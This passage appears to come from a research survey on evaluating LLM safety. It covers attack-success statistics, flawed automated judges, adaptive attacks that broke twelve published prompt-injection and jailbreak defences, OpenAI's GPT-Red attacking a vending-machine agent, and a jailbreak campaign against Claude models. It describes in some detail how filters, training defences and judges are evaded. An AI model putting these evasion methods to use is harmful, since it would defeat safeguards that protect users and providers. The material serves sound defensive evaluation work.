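| 0.01% | 9.5% | 63% |

When *p* is small, the formula is close to 1 − e^(−kp), which depends only on the product of *k* and *p*. Cutting *p* to a tenth therefore means the attacker needs ten times as many attempts for the same chance of success. This is a substantial gain if each attempt takes an hour of skilled work or if the provider closes accounts after a few suspicious messages, but it helps much less against someone with a script that can run all night.

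The formula uses the same *p* for every request, but some requests are much easier to break than others. Two models can therefore have the same mean ASR, say 20%, and differ under repetition. If 20% of requests always succeed against a model and the rest never do, 49 attempts at each request still break only 20% of them. If every request has a 20% chance of succeeding on each attempt, 49 attempts break practically all of them.

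For a given mean, the more unevenly the chances of success are spread over requests, the fewer requests an attacker breaks by repetition. Putting the mean ASR into the formula therefore gives an upper limit on the share of requests broken, as long as attempts are independent. This also explains the result of rerunning Huang and colleagues' experiment. More random wording left the mean almost unchanged but moved many requests from practically no chance of success to a small one, which is enough when the attacker gets 49 tries.

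The spread matters just as much for judging a safeguard. In an invented example, a model faces 100 harmful requests, ten of them easy (*p* = 50%) and ninety hard (*p* = 0.1%). One safeguard makes the easy requests as hard as the rest, while another blocks the hard ones completely and leaves the easy ones unchanged.

| | Mean ASR per attempt | Requests broken within 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 5.1% | 67% |
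| Easy requests made hard | 0.1% | 63% |
| Hard requests blocked completely | 5.0% | 10% |

The safeguard that reduces mean ASR by 98% barely slows an attacker who keeps trying, while the one that reduces it by 2% permanently blocks most of the requests. With ordinary users who ask once, the first safeguard works better.

In *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026) propose OPSA, a training method in which a model writes its own answers while a frozen copy of it, with extra safety instructions, guides it word by word. They compare OPSA with ThinkSafe, an earlier method that trains a model to imitate a fixed set of its own safe answers. They measured both the mean attack success rate over all attempts and the share of 159 harmful requests on which at least one attempt succeeded.

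These are the results for Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, against jailbreak templates written by people:

| Version of Qwen3-8B | Mean ASR | Requests broken at least once |
|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 31.5% | 100% |
| With ThinkSafe | 1.4% | 90.6% |
| With OPSA | 0.7% | 61.6% |

ThinkSafe cut the mean attack success rate by 96%, to 1.4%, yet at least one template still worked on 144 of the 159 requests (90.6%). Moving from ThinkSafe to OPSA changed the mean by only 0.7 percentage points but reduced the number of breakable requests from 144 to 98. ThinkSafe's mean could be so low with so many requests broken only if there were more than 60 attempts per request, so the few successes must have been spread thinly over nearly all the requests.

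The two measures can even move in opposite directions. On DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, the same templates had a higher mean ASR with OPSA than with ThinkSafe (31.5% against 26.1%), but the share of requests broken at least once was slightly lower (96.9% against 100%). On the 8-billion-parameter model in that family, attacks based on persuasion had a slightly lower mean ASR with OPSA but broke slightly more requests. Differences this small may be due to chance. Fu and colleagues also found OPSA did worse than ThinkSafe on three of the five models against PAIR, an attack in which another model keeps rewriting the request in response to feedback.

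The any-attempt rate rises with the number of attempts, so it means nothing unless the paper also gives that number.

### How a judge can hide or invent an improvement

Everything so far assumes that the judge is right. If it isn't, the reported ASR depends on two error rates as well as on the model. Write TPR for the share of truly harmful answers that the judge flags, and FPR for the share of harmless answers that it flags by mistake. Chouldechova and colleagues show that the expected ASR for single attempts is

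TPR · α + FPR · (1 − α).

If both error rates are the same for two models, the judge shrinks the difference between them but keeps the order, provided that it does better than chance. The trouble comes when the rates differ, which they easily can, since models have different styles. Here is an invented example with one old model and two possible successors:

| | True rate of harmful answers | Harmful answers flagged | Harmless answers flagged | Reported ASR |
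|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 20% | 90% | 5% | 22% |
| Successor that is twice as safe | 10% | 90% | 15% | 22.5% |
| Successor that is no safer | 20% | 50% | 5% | 14% |

The safer successor might give long, careful overviews where the old model refused, as OpenAI's safe-completion training encourages. The judge would misclassify more of these overviews than refusals as compliance, and the measured improvement would disappear. The other successor might put a disclaimer before its harmful answers. The judge would then fail to flag half of them, and the developer could report a 36% reduction when there was none.

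A judge can be equally accurate on two systems and still report different attack success rates when the true rates are the same. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems each give harmful answers half the time, and the judge correctly classifies 80% of each system's answers. It reports an attack success rate of 46% for the first system and 60% for the second, because its mistakes are mostly missed harmful answers on the first and mostly harmless answers flagged as harmful on the second.

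They also cite real results, from Andriushchenko and colleagues, in which changing the judge reversed which of two models had the higher ASR. A judge based on fixed rules gave an ASR of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a ChatGPT judge gave 64% for Haiku and 36% for Sonnet.

If a researcher knows both error rates for a model, a little algebra recovers the true rate:

α = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

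For the safer successor, this gives (22.5 − 15) / (90 − 15) = 10%, the correct rate. But the judge's error rates have to be measured on answers like those in the test. Maple and colleagues checked their judge, a set of language models working in stages, against 859 human-labelled answers. It missed 16.4% of the harmful answers and flagged 37.9% of the harmless ones as harmful.

In the benchmark, however, the judge flagged only 18.65% of answers under attack. At the measured error rates, it would have flagged 37.9% of answers even if every model were perfectly safe, so the formula would give a negative α. The judge must have raised far fewer false alarms on the benchmark than on the labelled set, which came from a different mix of prompts and models. Maple and colleagues advise against treating the absolute rates as precise, but they consider the judge stable enough to compare systems.

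### How often judges are wrong

In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) tested judges on the kind of answers that attacks produce. They took 100 requests from HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests, and sent them to four open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They sent some requests as written and altered others with automated attacks. A judge called StrongREJECT screened the answers, and people then rated 6,642 of those it had flagged as harmful.

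The ratings ran from 1 for an explicit refusal to 5 for full compliance, and 3 or higher counted as harmful. Raters judged whether the model was going along with the request, not whether its instructions would work, so an answer could count as harmful without giving real help. The team rated 2,370 answers itself and hired labellers for the rest. When it reviewed 90 of the hired labellers' verdicts, it agreed with 95% of them.

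Schwinn and colleagues then tested four other judges on a subset of 2,746 answers, half of them harmful, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. Average accuracy was only slightly better. HarmBench's own judge correctly classified 45% of Llama-3.1-8B's answers to plain requests and 58% of the larger Gemma model's. Moving the cut-off between "harmful" and "harmless" did not solve the problem. For the judge JailJudge, the chance of scoring a random harmful answer above a random harmless one ranged from 48% to 64% on Llama's answers, depending on the attack.

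The paper attributes the errors to three kinds of distribution shift. Attacks can produce garbled or strange answers, unlike the clear examples on which developers validate their judges. Models differ in style, so a judge that works on one may fail on another. Difficulty also varies by subject, and subtle propaganda is probably harder to recognise than explicit violence. These effects combine unpredictably, so a judge's accuracy on one attack and one model poorly predicts its accuracy on another pair.

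A judge's false alarms inflate the measured attack success rate much more when an attack makes repeated attempts. The Best-of-N attack makes small random changes to a request, up to 10,000 times in this study, and counts as a success if the judge flags any answer as harmful. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in a thousand, and its mistakes are independent, then 1,000 harmless answers have a 63% chance of producing at least one false "success". In one comparison of attacks, Best-of-N had the highest success rate before Schwinn and colleagues corrected for false alarms, and the lowest afterwards.

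They suggest several remedies:

- Collect several flagged answers per request instead of stopping at the first one.
- Multiply the ASR by the judge's *precision*, the share of flagged answers that are truly harmful.
- Test on requests where judges are more reliable. Their ReliableBench keeps 41 of the 100 requests, which raises average accuracy to 70%.
- Try new judges on JudgeStressTest, a set of 971 answers that at most one of the four judges got right.

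These remedies have drawbacks. Multiplying by precision removes false alarms but does not add back the harmful answers that the judge missed. For the old model in the invented example, precision is 18/22, or 82%, and the corrected ASR is 18%, although the true rate is 20%. ReliableBench makes the measurement more reliable by dropping the subjects that are hard to judge, but some of those may matter most.

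The "coin flip" result covers only answers that StrongREJECT had already flagged, because people rated no others. This left out the many obvious refusals. A judge that is right about 900 plain refusals and 55 of 100 difficult answers is 95.5% accurate overall, even though it is only 55% accurate on the difficult ones. The finding is still serious because the difficult answers determine the attack success rate, but it doesn't mean that judges are useless on ordinary safety tests. The design also cannot show how many harmful answers StrongREJECT missed.

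The paper also gives inconsistent figures for how many of the flagged answers were really harmful. It counts 1,437 as harmful and 5,205 as harmless, but gives the percentages as 78% harmful and 22% harmless, which match only if the counts are swapped.

The two common types of judge are classifiers that developers train for the task and general chat models that follow grading instructions. In a June 2026 comparison on 596 human-labelled HarmBench answers, the classifier caught 97.4% of the harmful answers, but 16.5% of the answers it flagged were harmless. When the three chat models flagged an answer, they were right 81% to 94% of the time, but they caught only 6% to 65% of the harmful answers. The same answers could therefore yield very different attack success rates depending on the judge.

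Harmless framing around a harmful answer reversed the chat models' verdicts 57% to 100% of the time, and a single refusal sentence at the start did so 39% to 88% of the time. Such framing changed at most 6.7% of the classifier's verdicts, though an attack that exploited the classifier's internals reversed 21 of 30. The invented model that adds disclaimers to harmful answers is therefore quite realistic. If training taught a model to apologise first and help anyway, a chat-model judge's scores could wrongly show a large safety gain.

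Commercial security testing has the same weakness. *When Scanners Lie* (Erez, Hofman and colleagues at Fujitsu, 2026) examined Garak, a widely used open-source program that sends a model many kinds of attack and reports an ASR for each. Most of Garak's built-in judges look for fixed words or patterns. The researchers used the language model Grok-4.1 to judge the same set of about 23,000 prompts and answers again. Its verdicts differed from Garak's on more than 5% of answers in 22 of 25 attack categories, and on more than half of the answers in six.

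The paper used GPT-5.2 as a referee to determine which judge was better. In the 22 unstable categories, Garak's own judges agreed with GPT-5.2 72% of the time and Grok-4.1 agreed with it 89% of the time, though Garak's simple rules did better in four categories. GPT-5.2 agreed with a human on 93% of 200 answers, but the paper's first author was the only human who checked them.

Erez and colleagues also report that ASRs can vary by up to 33 percentage points either way, depending on the judge. This range is a worst case that they did not observe. If a judge and the referee disagree on 33% of answers, their ASRs differ by 33 points only if every disagreement goes in the same direction, and they are identical if half go each way.

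Even a single judge can give different verdicts on the same response, because a language model's output may be partly random. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026), researchers at Qualcomm, counted an attack as successful only if the judge returned ten harmful verdicts in a row. ASRs were 12 to 24 points lower than with one verdict. When they turned off the randomness in the judge, the drop disappeared. Some of the tests had only ten prompts, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain. Turning off the randomness is easy and makes verdicts repeatable, though not necessarily correct.

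### Making automated judges usable

The strongest argument for automated judges is the number of answers that need grading. A Best-of-N attack with up to 10,000 tries per request, run on 100 requests and four models, could produce 4 million answers. A person who spent one minute on each answer and worked 2,000 hours a year would need about 33 years to grade them. Without automated judges, researchers would have to run far smaller tests, with wider confidence intervals and weaker attacks.

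Judges can also do well when they have precise instructions. In *BARC-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents, GPT-5.6 Sol judged each attempt against a list of unsafe actions written for that task. It agreed with the majority of three human reviewers on 90.0% of 300 attempts, while pairs of reviewers agreed 93.3% of the time. However, the reviewers saw the judge's verdicts, which may have made them more likely to agree with it. *JailMeter* strips an answer down to the material relevant to the harmful request before judging it. It correctly judged 97.27% of 330 difficult answers, none of which were refusals.

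Errors that distort attack success rates can also leave the ranking of models mostly intact. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) compares a simple keyword judge with a language-model judge on 79 target models. The two gave different rates, but their rankings of the models had a correlation of 0.87. This is good evidence that automated judges can separate weak models from strong ones. It is weaker evidence that they can compare two successive versions of one model, which may rank close together and differ mainly in how they phrase their answers.

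Judges tend to make the same mistakes, which limits how much a majority vote can improve accuracy. If five judges were each right 80% of the time and made their mistakes independently, a majority vote would be right 94% of the time. But Schwinn and colleagues found requests on which their four judges were nearly unanimous and mostly wrong. In Erez and colleagues' test, a majority vote of three language models was right 88.1% of the time, slightly less often than the best of the three alone.

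Judges on a panel can also agree because they share a standard. *Latent Safety Probes* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.80 between two large general models, but only 0.24 and 0.28 between each of them and a specialised safety classifier. The two general models would nearly always decide a majority vote among the three, but these figures don't show that they were right. Panels are probably most useful for finding the answers that people should read.

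A stronger judge helps more with answers a cheaper judge was unsure about than with its confident mistakes. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 on ten harmful answers that a cheaper judge had confidently passed as safe. Both caught the same one and missed the other nine. Among answers the cheaper judge had been unsure about, GPT-5.6 Sol caught eight of the nine harmful ones. It also wrongly flagged 25.8% of the harmless ones, compared with 58.1% for the older GPT-4o mini. A system that passes only uncertain cases to a better judge will therefore leave most of the confident mistakes in place.

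Human checks of a judge don't have to cover every answer. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting the judge's errors separately for each target model and each type of attack, so that readers can see whether the errors favour one model or attack over another. To check a claim that a new model is safer than an old one, people should read samples from both without knowing which model wrote which answer. The samples should include unflagged answers as well as flagged ones, because any harmful answers the judge missed will be among the unflagged ones. In FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), for instance, the automated judges wrongly flagged 2.3% of harmless answers but missed 23.6% of real jailbreaks.

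Most unflagged answers are refusals, so reading them at random is tedious. It takes less work to sample refusals and substantive answers separately and weight the results by how common each kind is. *Jev-as-a-Reward* does this for a group of answers that was 94.5% refusals.

Sample size limits what a check of the judge can detect. If 80 of 100 flagged answers are harmful, the 95% Wilson interval for the judge's precision is 71% to 87%. Checking 100 flagged answers per model would reveal a large bias towards one model, but not a bias of a few percentage points.

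Results from a poor judge can still be useful. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that its judge counted many refusals as compliance, and uses human labels to correct its vulnerability figures. Better judges can also be inexpensive. Erez and colleagues raised accuracy from 72% to 81.9% for an extra 15 cents per scan by replacing only the few Garak judges that benefited most from replacement.

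Human labels also have limits. When nine people labelled 40 answers for Maple and colleagues, their reliability was 0.88 on whether an answer was unsafe, but only 0.63 on how much practical help it gave and 0.54 on whether it treated the harmful behaviour as acceptable. A single person then labelled the remaining 819 answers.

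## Twelve defences retested by attackers who adapt

If a test's attacks are weak, even a perfect judge will report a low attack success rate, because it can only grade the answers those attacks bring out. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences with methods fitted to each one's design. The developers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

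Ten of the 12 tests concern *prompt injection*, in which an attacker plants instructions in an email, web page or other material that an AI agent reads while working for someone else. The user is innocent, and the attacker usually wants the agent to do something, such as send him private files. The other two tests concern jailbreaks, in which the user himself wants the harmful help. The lesson about testing applies to both, but most of the study's figures are not rates of harmful compliance.

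### Why known attacks give only a lower bound

Let *A* be all the attacks that a threat model allows, and *T* the known attacks in a fixed test. Write *R(A)* for the share of harmful requests that at least one attack in *A* breaks, and *R(T)* for the share that at least one attack in *T* breaks. Every attack in *T* is also in *A*, so

R(T) ≤ R(A).

The test result is a lower bound on the worst case. If a developer trains or tunes a defence on the attacks in *T*, or on others much like them, *R(T)* falls, but *R(A)* may not fall at all, because the attacker can choose an attack from *A* that the developer never saw.

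Here is an invented example with 100 harmful requests and two possible defences:

| | Requests broken by known attacks | Requests broken by an adaptive attacker |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 60 | 95 |
| Filter tuned on the known attacks | 2 | 93 |
| Training that helps against attacks in general | 20 | 40 |

The filter cuts the success rate of the known attacks by 97%, and the training cuts it by 67%. Against the adaptive attacker, the filter cuts it by 2% and the training by 58%, so anyone who chose between them on the fixed test would pick the defence that is weaker against that attacker.

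This shows that a fixed test can't distinguish a defence that stops only the known attacks it was tuned on from one that also stops new attacks. Some of what a model learns from known attacks may still generalise. An adaptive attack also gives only a lower bound on a defence's vulnerability, though usually a higher one. Nasr and colleagues write that the most an evaluation can do is "fail to prove that the defense is broken".

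*Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) reports results for Meta-SecAlign, one of the 12 defences, which trains a model to ignore instructions in untrusted text. It cut the success rate of ordinary injections from 18.7% to zero over 2,002 test episodes. But when the planted instruction took effect only after a later, innocent message from the user, the attack still worked 11.8% of the time.

A developer can also lower the measured rate by building the test's judge into the defence. Rando and colleagues point out that a system that blocks every answer the judge would flag will by definition score as perfectly safe, even if the judge misclassifies some answers.

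### Two earlier retests

In 2018, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner similarly retested nine image-recognition defences, all from papers accepted at one leading machine-learning conference. The defences were supposed to stop small changes to an image from fooling a classifier. Standard attacks follow the gradient, which shows how to change each pixel to increase the classifier's error. Seven of the nine defences worked mainly by making the gradient useless, so the standard attacks failed even though images that could fool the classifier still existed. Using attacks that worked around the missing gradient, they broke six of the seven completely and the seventh partly.

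After that, researchers came to expect anyone who proposed a defence to attack it with methods designed for it. This improved testing, but in 2020 Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues still broke 13 more defences whose developers had tried to run adaptive tests. Developers who want their defence to work may stop attacking it too early.

One kind of defence held up reasonably well in 2018. It was a form of adversarial training in which the developer searches at every step for the strongest attack on the current model and trains the model on it. This gave real protection against the kind of image change used in training.

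*Circuit breakers*, a 2024 defence for language models, trains a model so that the internal activity leading to a harmful answer is diverted and the answer breaks down. It did very well against automated single-message attacks. Later that year, people experienced in attacking models held multi-turn conversations with several defended models, including one with circuit breakers. They got harmful answers to more than 70% of HarmBench requests, while automated single-message attacks had succeeded less than 10% of the time.

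That result made it much harder to justify an evaluation without human testers and longer conversations. The testers also published 537 of their successful conversations, which other developers can replay against their own models as another fixed test.

Automated attacks could also do better when adapted. *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*, also from 2024, reports 100% success against about a dozen models, with GPT-4 as the judge. One was R2D2, which its developers had trained specifically to resist GCG, the automated search for added characters described earlier.

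### The twelve defences and the attacks on them

The defences fall into four kinds:

- Prompting defences add text around the input. Spotlighting uses markers to separate trusted text from untrusted, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, and RPO adds a passage that its developers optimised against known jailbreaks.
- Training defences change the model itself. Besides circuit breakers, they include StruQ and Meta-SecAlign, which teach a model to follow the user's prompt and treat everything else as data.
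- Filters are safety classifiers that look for attacks: Protect AI Detector, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor.
- Secret-based detectors rely on something the attacker supposedly doesn't know. Data Sentinel asks a second model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the incoming text, and treats failure as a sign of injected instructions. MELON runs the agent again with a different, harmless task. If the agent takes the same actions as before, the instructions probably came from the text and not from the user.

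For most of the prompt-injection tests, Nasr and colleagues used an automated search. A language model generated an attack, then received the defended system's response and a score from another model before generating the next attack. This was repeated up to 800 times per task. The tasks were 80 cases from AgentDojo, a public test in which an agent handles tasks such as email, calendars and travel bookings. When the defence was a filter, the attacker also received the filter's confidence score.

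In other tests they used reinforcement learning, retraining the attacking model on its own results. This model had 32 sessions of five tries for each test case and could read the methods section of the paper describing the defence. Its scores depended on the probabilities that the target assigned to particular words, which many commercial services don't reveal.

| Defence | Kind | Fixed or weaker attack | Adaptive attack | Attacker's method |
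|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Prompting | 28% | 99% | Search, 800 tries |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Prompting | 21% | 95% | Search, 800 tries |
| RPO | Prompting | 0% | 98% | Reinforcement learning with word probabilities |
| Circuit breakers | Training | 8% | 100% | Reinforcement learning with word probabilities |
| StruQ | Training | 62% | 100% | Reinforcement learning with word probabilities |
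| Meta-SecAlign | Training | 5% | 96% | Search, 800 tries |
| Protect AI Detector | Filter | 15% | 90% | Search, 800 tries, filter's score visible |
| PromptGuard | Filter | 26% | 94% | Search, 800 tries, filter's score visible |
| PIGuard | Filter | 0% | 71% | Search, 800 tries, filter's score visible |
| Model Armor | Filter | 0% or 28% | 90% | Search, 800 tries, filter's score visible |
| Data Sentinel | Secret-based | 0% | about 80% | Reinforcement learning with word probabilities |
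| MELON | Secret-based | 0% | 89% | Search, 800 tries |

The rates for fixed or weaker attacks come from the study's main chart, as transcribed by Willison (2025) in *New prompt injection papers*. According to the caption, they are results of the attacks in the original papers. But most of the AgentDojo figures match Nasr and colleagues' own run of a single standard injection against Gemini 2.5 Pro, so they sometimes differ from what the developers reported. Meta-SecAlign's developers, for example, had reported 2%. For Model Armor, the rate is 0% in the chart but 28% in the detailed results.

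Even the fixed attack had a success rate clearly too high to call near-zero against five defences, including 62% against StruQ, so the contrast with adaptive attacks is less stark than the abstract suggests.

The fixed attack gave some information about how the defences ranked. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, PIGuard and MELON had the lowest rates under both the fixed and adaptive attacks. But the fixed rates were far below the adaptive ones. Without any defence, the model had a fixed rate of 30% and an adaptive rate of 100%. PIGuard reduced these to 0% and 71%.

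PIGuard also cut the share of AgentDojo's tasks that Gemini 2.5 Pro completed from 74% to 39%. A filter that blocks a lot of legitimate work will block some attacks along with it, so PIGuard might stop fewer attacks if someone adjusted it to be tolerable in daily use.

With no defence, the fixed attacks had a 0% success rate against GPT-5 Mini, while the adaptive search succeeded on 75% of tasks. The fixed attacks therefore could not show whether adding a defence helped. Spotlighting reduced the adaptive attacker's success rate to 47% and PIGuard reduced it to 49%, while PromptGuard made no difference. Nasr and colleagues conclude that prompting defences do not improve robustness. That fits three of their four models but seems too strong for GPT-5 Mini, although they expect a larger budget would break it as well.

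The evidence on harmful compliance itself is the attack success rates of 98% against RPO and 100% against circuit breakers. In both tests, the attacker's score included HarmBench's classifier, one of the judges that did poorly on difficult answers in *A Coin Flip for Safety*. Nasr and colleagues write that they checked every attack by hand to make sure it wasn't exploiting flaws in the scoring, which makes a large error less likely.

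### Whether real attackers could do this

Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence works, rather than how hard it is to break. They also assumed that the attacker knows how the defence works, a security rule they trace to Kerckhoffs's 1883 work on military ciphers. The reason for the rule is that a system that is safe only while its design stays secret will fail once someone learns the design.

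On Gemini 2.5 Pro, successful attacks usually needed far fewer than the 800 tries allowed. The median was 13 tries with no defence and between 14 and 46 with one, which a program can make quickly. These medians understate the difficulty, most of all for PIGuard, because they leave out the tasks that the search never broke.

The assumption that the attacker can see the filter's confidence score is more generous to him. Someone who sends a malicious email doesn't normally see that score or anything else inside the victim's assistant. But he may be able to practise beforehand, since three of the four filters are open models that anyone can run, and he can buy an account with the same assistant and test attacks on it.

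Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) describe such a rehearsal in *GPT-Red*. They gave GPT-Red, an attacking model trained at OpenAI, a description of the AI agent that ran a vending machine in the company's office and a simulation to practise on. GPT-Red then attacked the real agent and achieved all three of its goals: changing a price, ordering an expensive item to sell cheaply, and cancelling another customer's order.

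Keeping MELON secret from the attacker helped somewhat. On Llama 3.3 70B, the search succeeded on 76% of tasks when it had no information about MELON and on 95% when it had full information.

Nasr and colleagues also ran a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Participants could watch the agent's reasoning and actions, but they didn't know which defences they faced, if any. People and the automated search both attacked 29 combinations of task, model and defence. At least one person succeeded on every combination, while the search succeeded on 69%. Part of this gap comes from comparing many people with a single run of a program. Three people attempted all 29 combinations. The best succeeded on 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

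An attack described as "adaptive" can still be weak. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) retested six of the 12 defences on a small open model with six adaptive attacks. The average success rates were between 16% and 34%, compared with 32% for the undefended model. Prompt Sandwiching halved the success rate in these tests but had barely helped in most of Nasr and colleagues' tests. The two studies used different models and test cases, so their results don't contradict each other, but a developer who ran only the milder attacks could have reported that the defence worked.

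*PISmith* (2026) shows how much attack success depends on the attacker within one set-up. Against an 8-billion-parameter version of Meta-SecAlign, three search methods had average success rates of 11%, 16% and 21%. An earlier attacker trained by reinforcement learning reached 48% with one try and 70% within ten, and PISmith's own trained attacker did even better.

A fixed test can also make a defence look worse than it is. In *IH-Challenge* (2026), an output monitor appeared to do little against fixed attacks. When the researchers trained an attacker against the same model, the attacker's success rate rose from a low level during training, but it stayed lower with the monitor than without it.

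### What it is worth to slow an attacker down

Nasr and colleagues would not call a defence robust if a few days of computing is enough to break it, even if it makes the attacker work ten times as long. They do accept that filters are useful for stopping unsophisticated attackers, which most attackers probably are.

In the contest, 11.1% of submissions succeeded against one undefended version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 0.4% succeeded once MELON was added. Participants needed about 28 times as many attempts per success on average, which is a large obstacle when each attempt risks a ban. But the contest results were erratic. With PromptGuard, the success rate against Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from 9.3% to 23.8%. The filter is unlikely to have made attacks easier, so participants may have improved or reused attacks that had already worked.

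Willison, a software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", is unimpressed by partial protection. In application security, he writes, "99% is a failing grade", because a motivated attacker will find the remaining 1%. This argument is most convincing when an attack can be reused. An attacker who finds a working injection can send it to a million inboxes, so the effort of finding it hardly matters. But Willison also sees an advantage in central services like ChatGPT, whose operators can watch for new attacks across all users and stop them quickly.

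How much a breakable defence reduces harmful compliance depends on how often the attacker needs to succeed. Someone who wants a single set of weapon instructions has to break the defence only once, while someone who needs steady help over months has to keep finding new attacks as the provider closes holes. This is one argument for the layered classifiers in products such as Claude Fable 5, and for measuring the effort an attack takes as well as its success rate.

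### Defences that have held up since

The clearest reply from the defenders' side is *SecPO*, in which Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) concede that adaptive attacks break Meta-SecAlign more than 95% of the time and propose a replacement. Two of them, Chen and Wagner, had helped to build Meta-SecAlign, and Wagner also co-wrote the 2018 retest. Another co-author, Sitawarin, was a main contributor to the attack study.

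They blame two faults in the old training. One is that, to keep the model useful, it penalises the model for drifting too far from its original behaviour on the same input. But when the input contains an injection, the original model often obeys it, so the penalty pulls the new model back towards the behaviour that training should remove.

SecPO changes the point of comparison. The ideal model would respond to an injected input exactly as the original model responds to the same input with the injection taken out:

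π_ideal(y | x_injected) = π_original(y | x_clean),

where π(*y* | *x*) is the probability of answer *y* to input *x*. During training, the developers insert the injections themselves, so they always have the clean version and can calculate the right-hand side. The penalty then pulls the model towards safe behaviour.

The other fault was training on weak, fixed attacks. Chen and colleagues instead search for strong attacks during training, choosing the best of up to 240 candidates for each example. This is the approach that held up for image classifiers in 2018.

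They then used the search attack from *The Attacker Moves Second*, with 800 attempts per task. It succeeded on 8.8% of AgentDojo tasks against SecPO, compared with 78.8% against Meta-SecAlign. Across three kinds of adaptive attack, the highest success rate was 13.3% against SecPO and 94.0% against Meta-SecAlign. The SecPO model showed no noticeable loss on nine tests of ordinary ability. If the AgentDojo test again had 80 tasks, 8.8% would be seven of them, and the 95% Wilson interval would run from about 4% to 17%. These results are for one model with 27 billion parameters, and the main tests cover only attackers who can't see its weights. Outsiders who design an attack specifically against SecPO may do better.

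OpenAI used a similar method on a much larger scale. Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-Red against a changing population of defending models, rewarding it for successful attacks and the defenders for resisting while still finishing their tasks. They then used its attacks to train GPT-5.6. In an exercise excluded from that training, GPT-Red could query the model and revise its attacks but could alter only one piece of what the agent read, and it succeeded less than 4% of the time.

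GPT-Red helped both to train and to test GPT-5.6, so the model may have learned to resist GPT-Red's particular attacks as well as attacks in general. The researchers held back some attacks and scenarios because they were especially hard or different, and the model resisted between just over 50% and 89% of these attacks, depending on the set. It also resisted every human attack they replayed from a 2025 contest, but those attackers had no chance to adapt to GPT-5.6. GPT-Red has had less training on jailbreaks for harmful content than on prompt injection, so its results are weaker evidence about harmful compliance.

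Other developers have stopped relying on the model to resist prompt injection. In CaMeL and Progent, ordinary software outside the model checks each action against fixed rules, so the agent can't send money to a stranger even if an injection has led it to try. Nasr and colleagues left some of the strongest candidates out of their 12. They excluded defences that fix the agent's plan before it reads any untrusted text, because their attacks would have been guaranteed to fail on most of the chosen tasks. They note that such defences suit only some tasks and limit what the agent can do.

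Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, tested Progent on a small open model. Progent cut the success rate of fixed attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack written with Progent in mind succeeded 2.6% of the time. They used only one hand-written template and call the result a single small data point. Software that checks actions also does little against jailbreaks, because the harm is in the text of the answer and there is no action to block.

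Guards designed to recognise attacks have had mixed results. *Defense-as-Skill* (2026) tests SkillSonar, a guard for agents that load add-on skills. After the attacker had three rounds to adapt to the guard, the attacker's success rate was 8.3% in attacks on privacy and data, compared with 43.3% with no guard. In attacks on the integrity of a skill's specification, the rate was 43.3% with the guard and 53.3% without it.

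*Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) presents a jailbreak detector that uses patterns in a model's internal activity. Adaptive attacks got a harmful answer past it at most 19% of the time on average, compared with 74% for earlier detectors. The detector's developers designed those attacks themselves and ran them on Llama 2, a model from 2023. Many image-classifier defences also passed their developers' tests but failed when other people attacked them.

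## Three Claude models under the same attack campaign

Outside researchers can check whether a new model resists attacks better than the last one by running the same attacks on both. Working at the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence in Turin, Franco (2026) tested three Anthropic models this way in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*. Less than half as many attacks succeeded against Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, as against the older Claude Opus 4.8. Three times as many succeeded against Fable 5's successor, Fable 5.1, released in September, as against Fable 5.

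### The attacks and the judges

The campaign used 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories, from fraud and malware to child safety. Open-weight models without safety training wrote the attacks and saw at most the text that the target sent back. Franco used four kinds of attack:

- Tree search (TAP) writes several versions of a request, scores the target's replies, drops the weak versions and develops the promising ones over up to three rounds.
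- Iterative refinement (PAIR) rewrites one request after each refusal.
- Persuasion (PAP) rewrites the request once in a more persuasive form, without seeing any reply.
- Static obfuscation (H4RM3L) applies six fixed disguises, such as encodings and role-play templates, whatever the target.

A scoring model flagged possible successes during the attacks, and five judge models from five companies then assessed every flagged answer. Franco counted a jailbreak only if at least four judges called the answer harmful. Four of the judges each called 58% to 67% of the flagged answers harmful, but Gemini 3.8 Flash called only 20% harmful. All four other judges therefore probably agreed on most confirmed jailbreaks, which is a fairly strict standard. The judges did not assess harmful answers that the scoring model missed.

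| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| Persuasion | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Tree search and persuasion combined | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| Iterative refinement | 7.66% | 4.70% | not run |
| Static obfuscation | 0.17% | 0.04% | not run |

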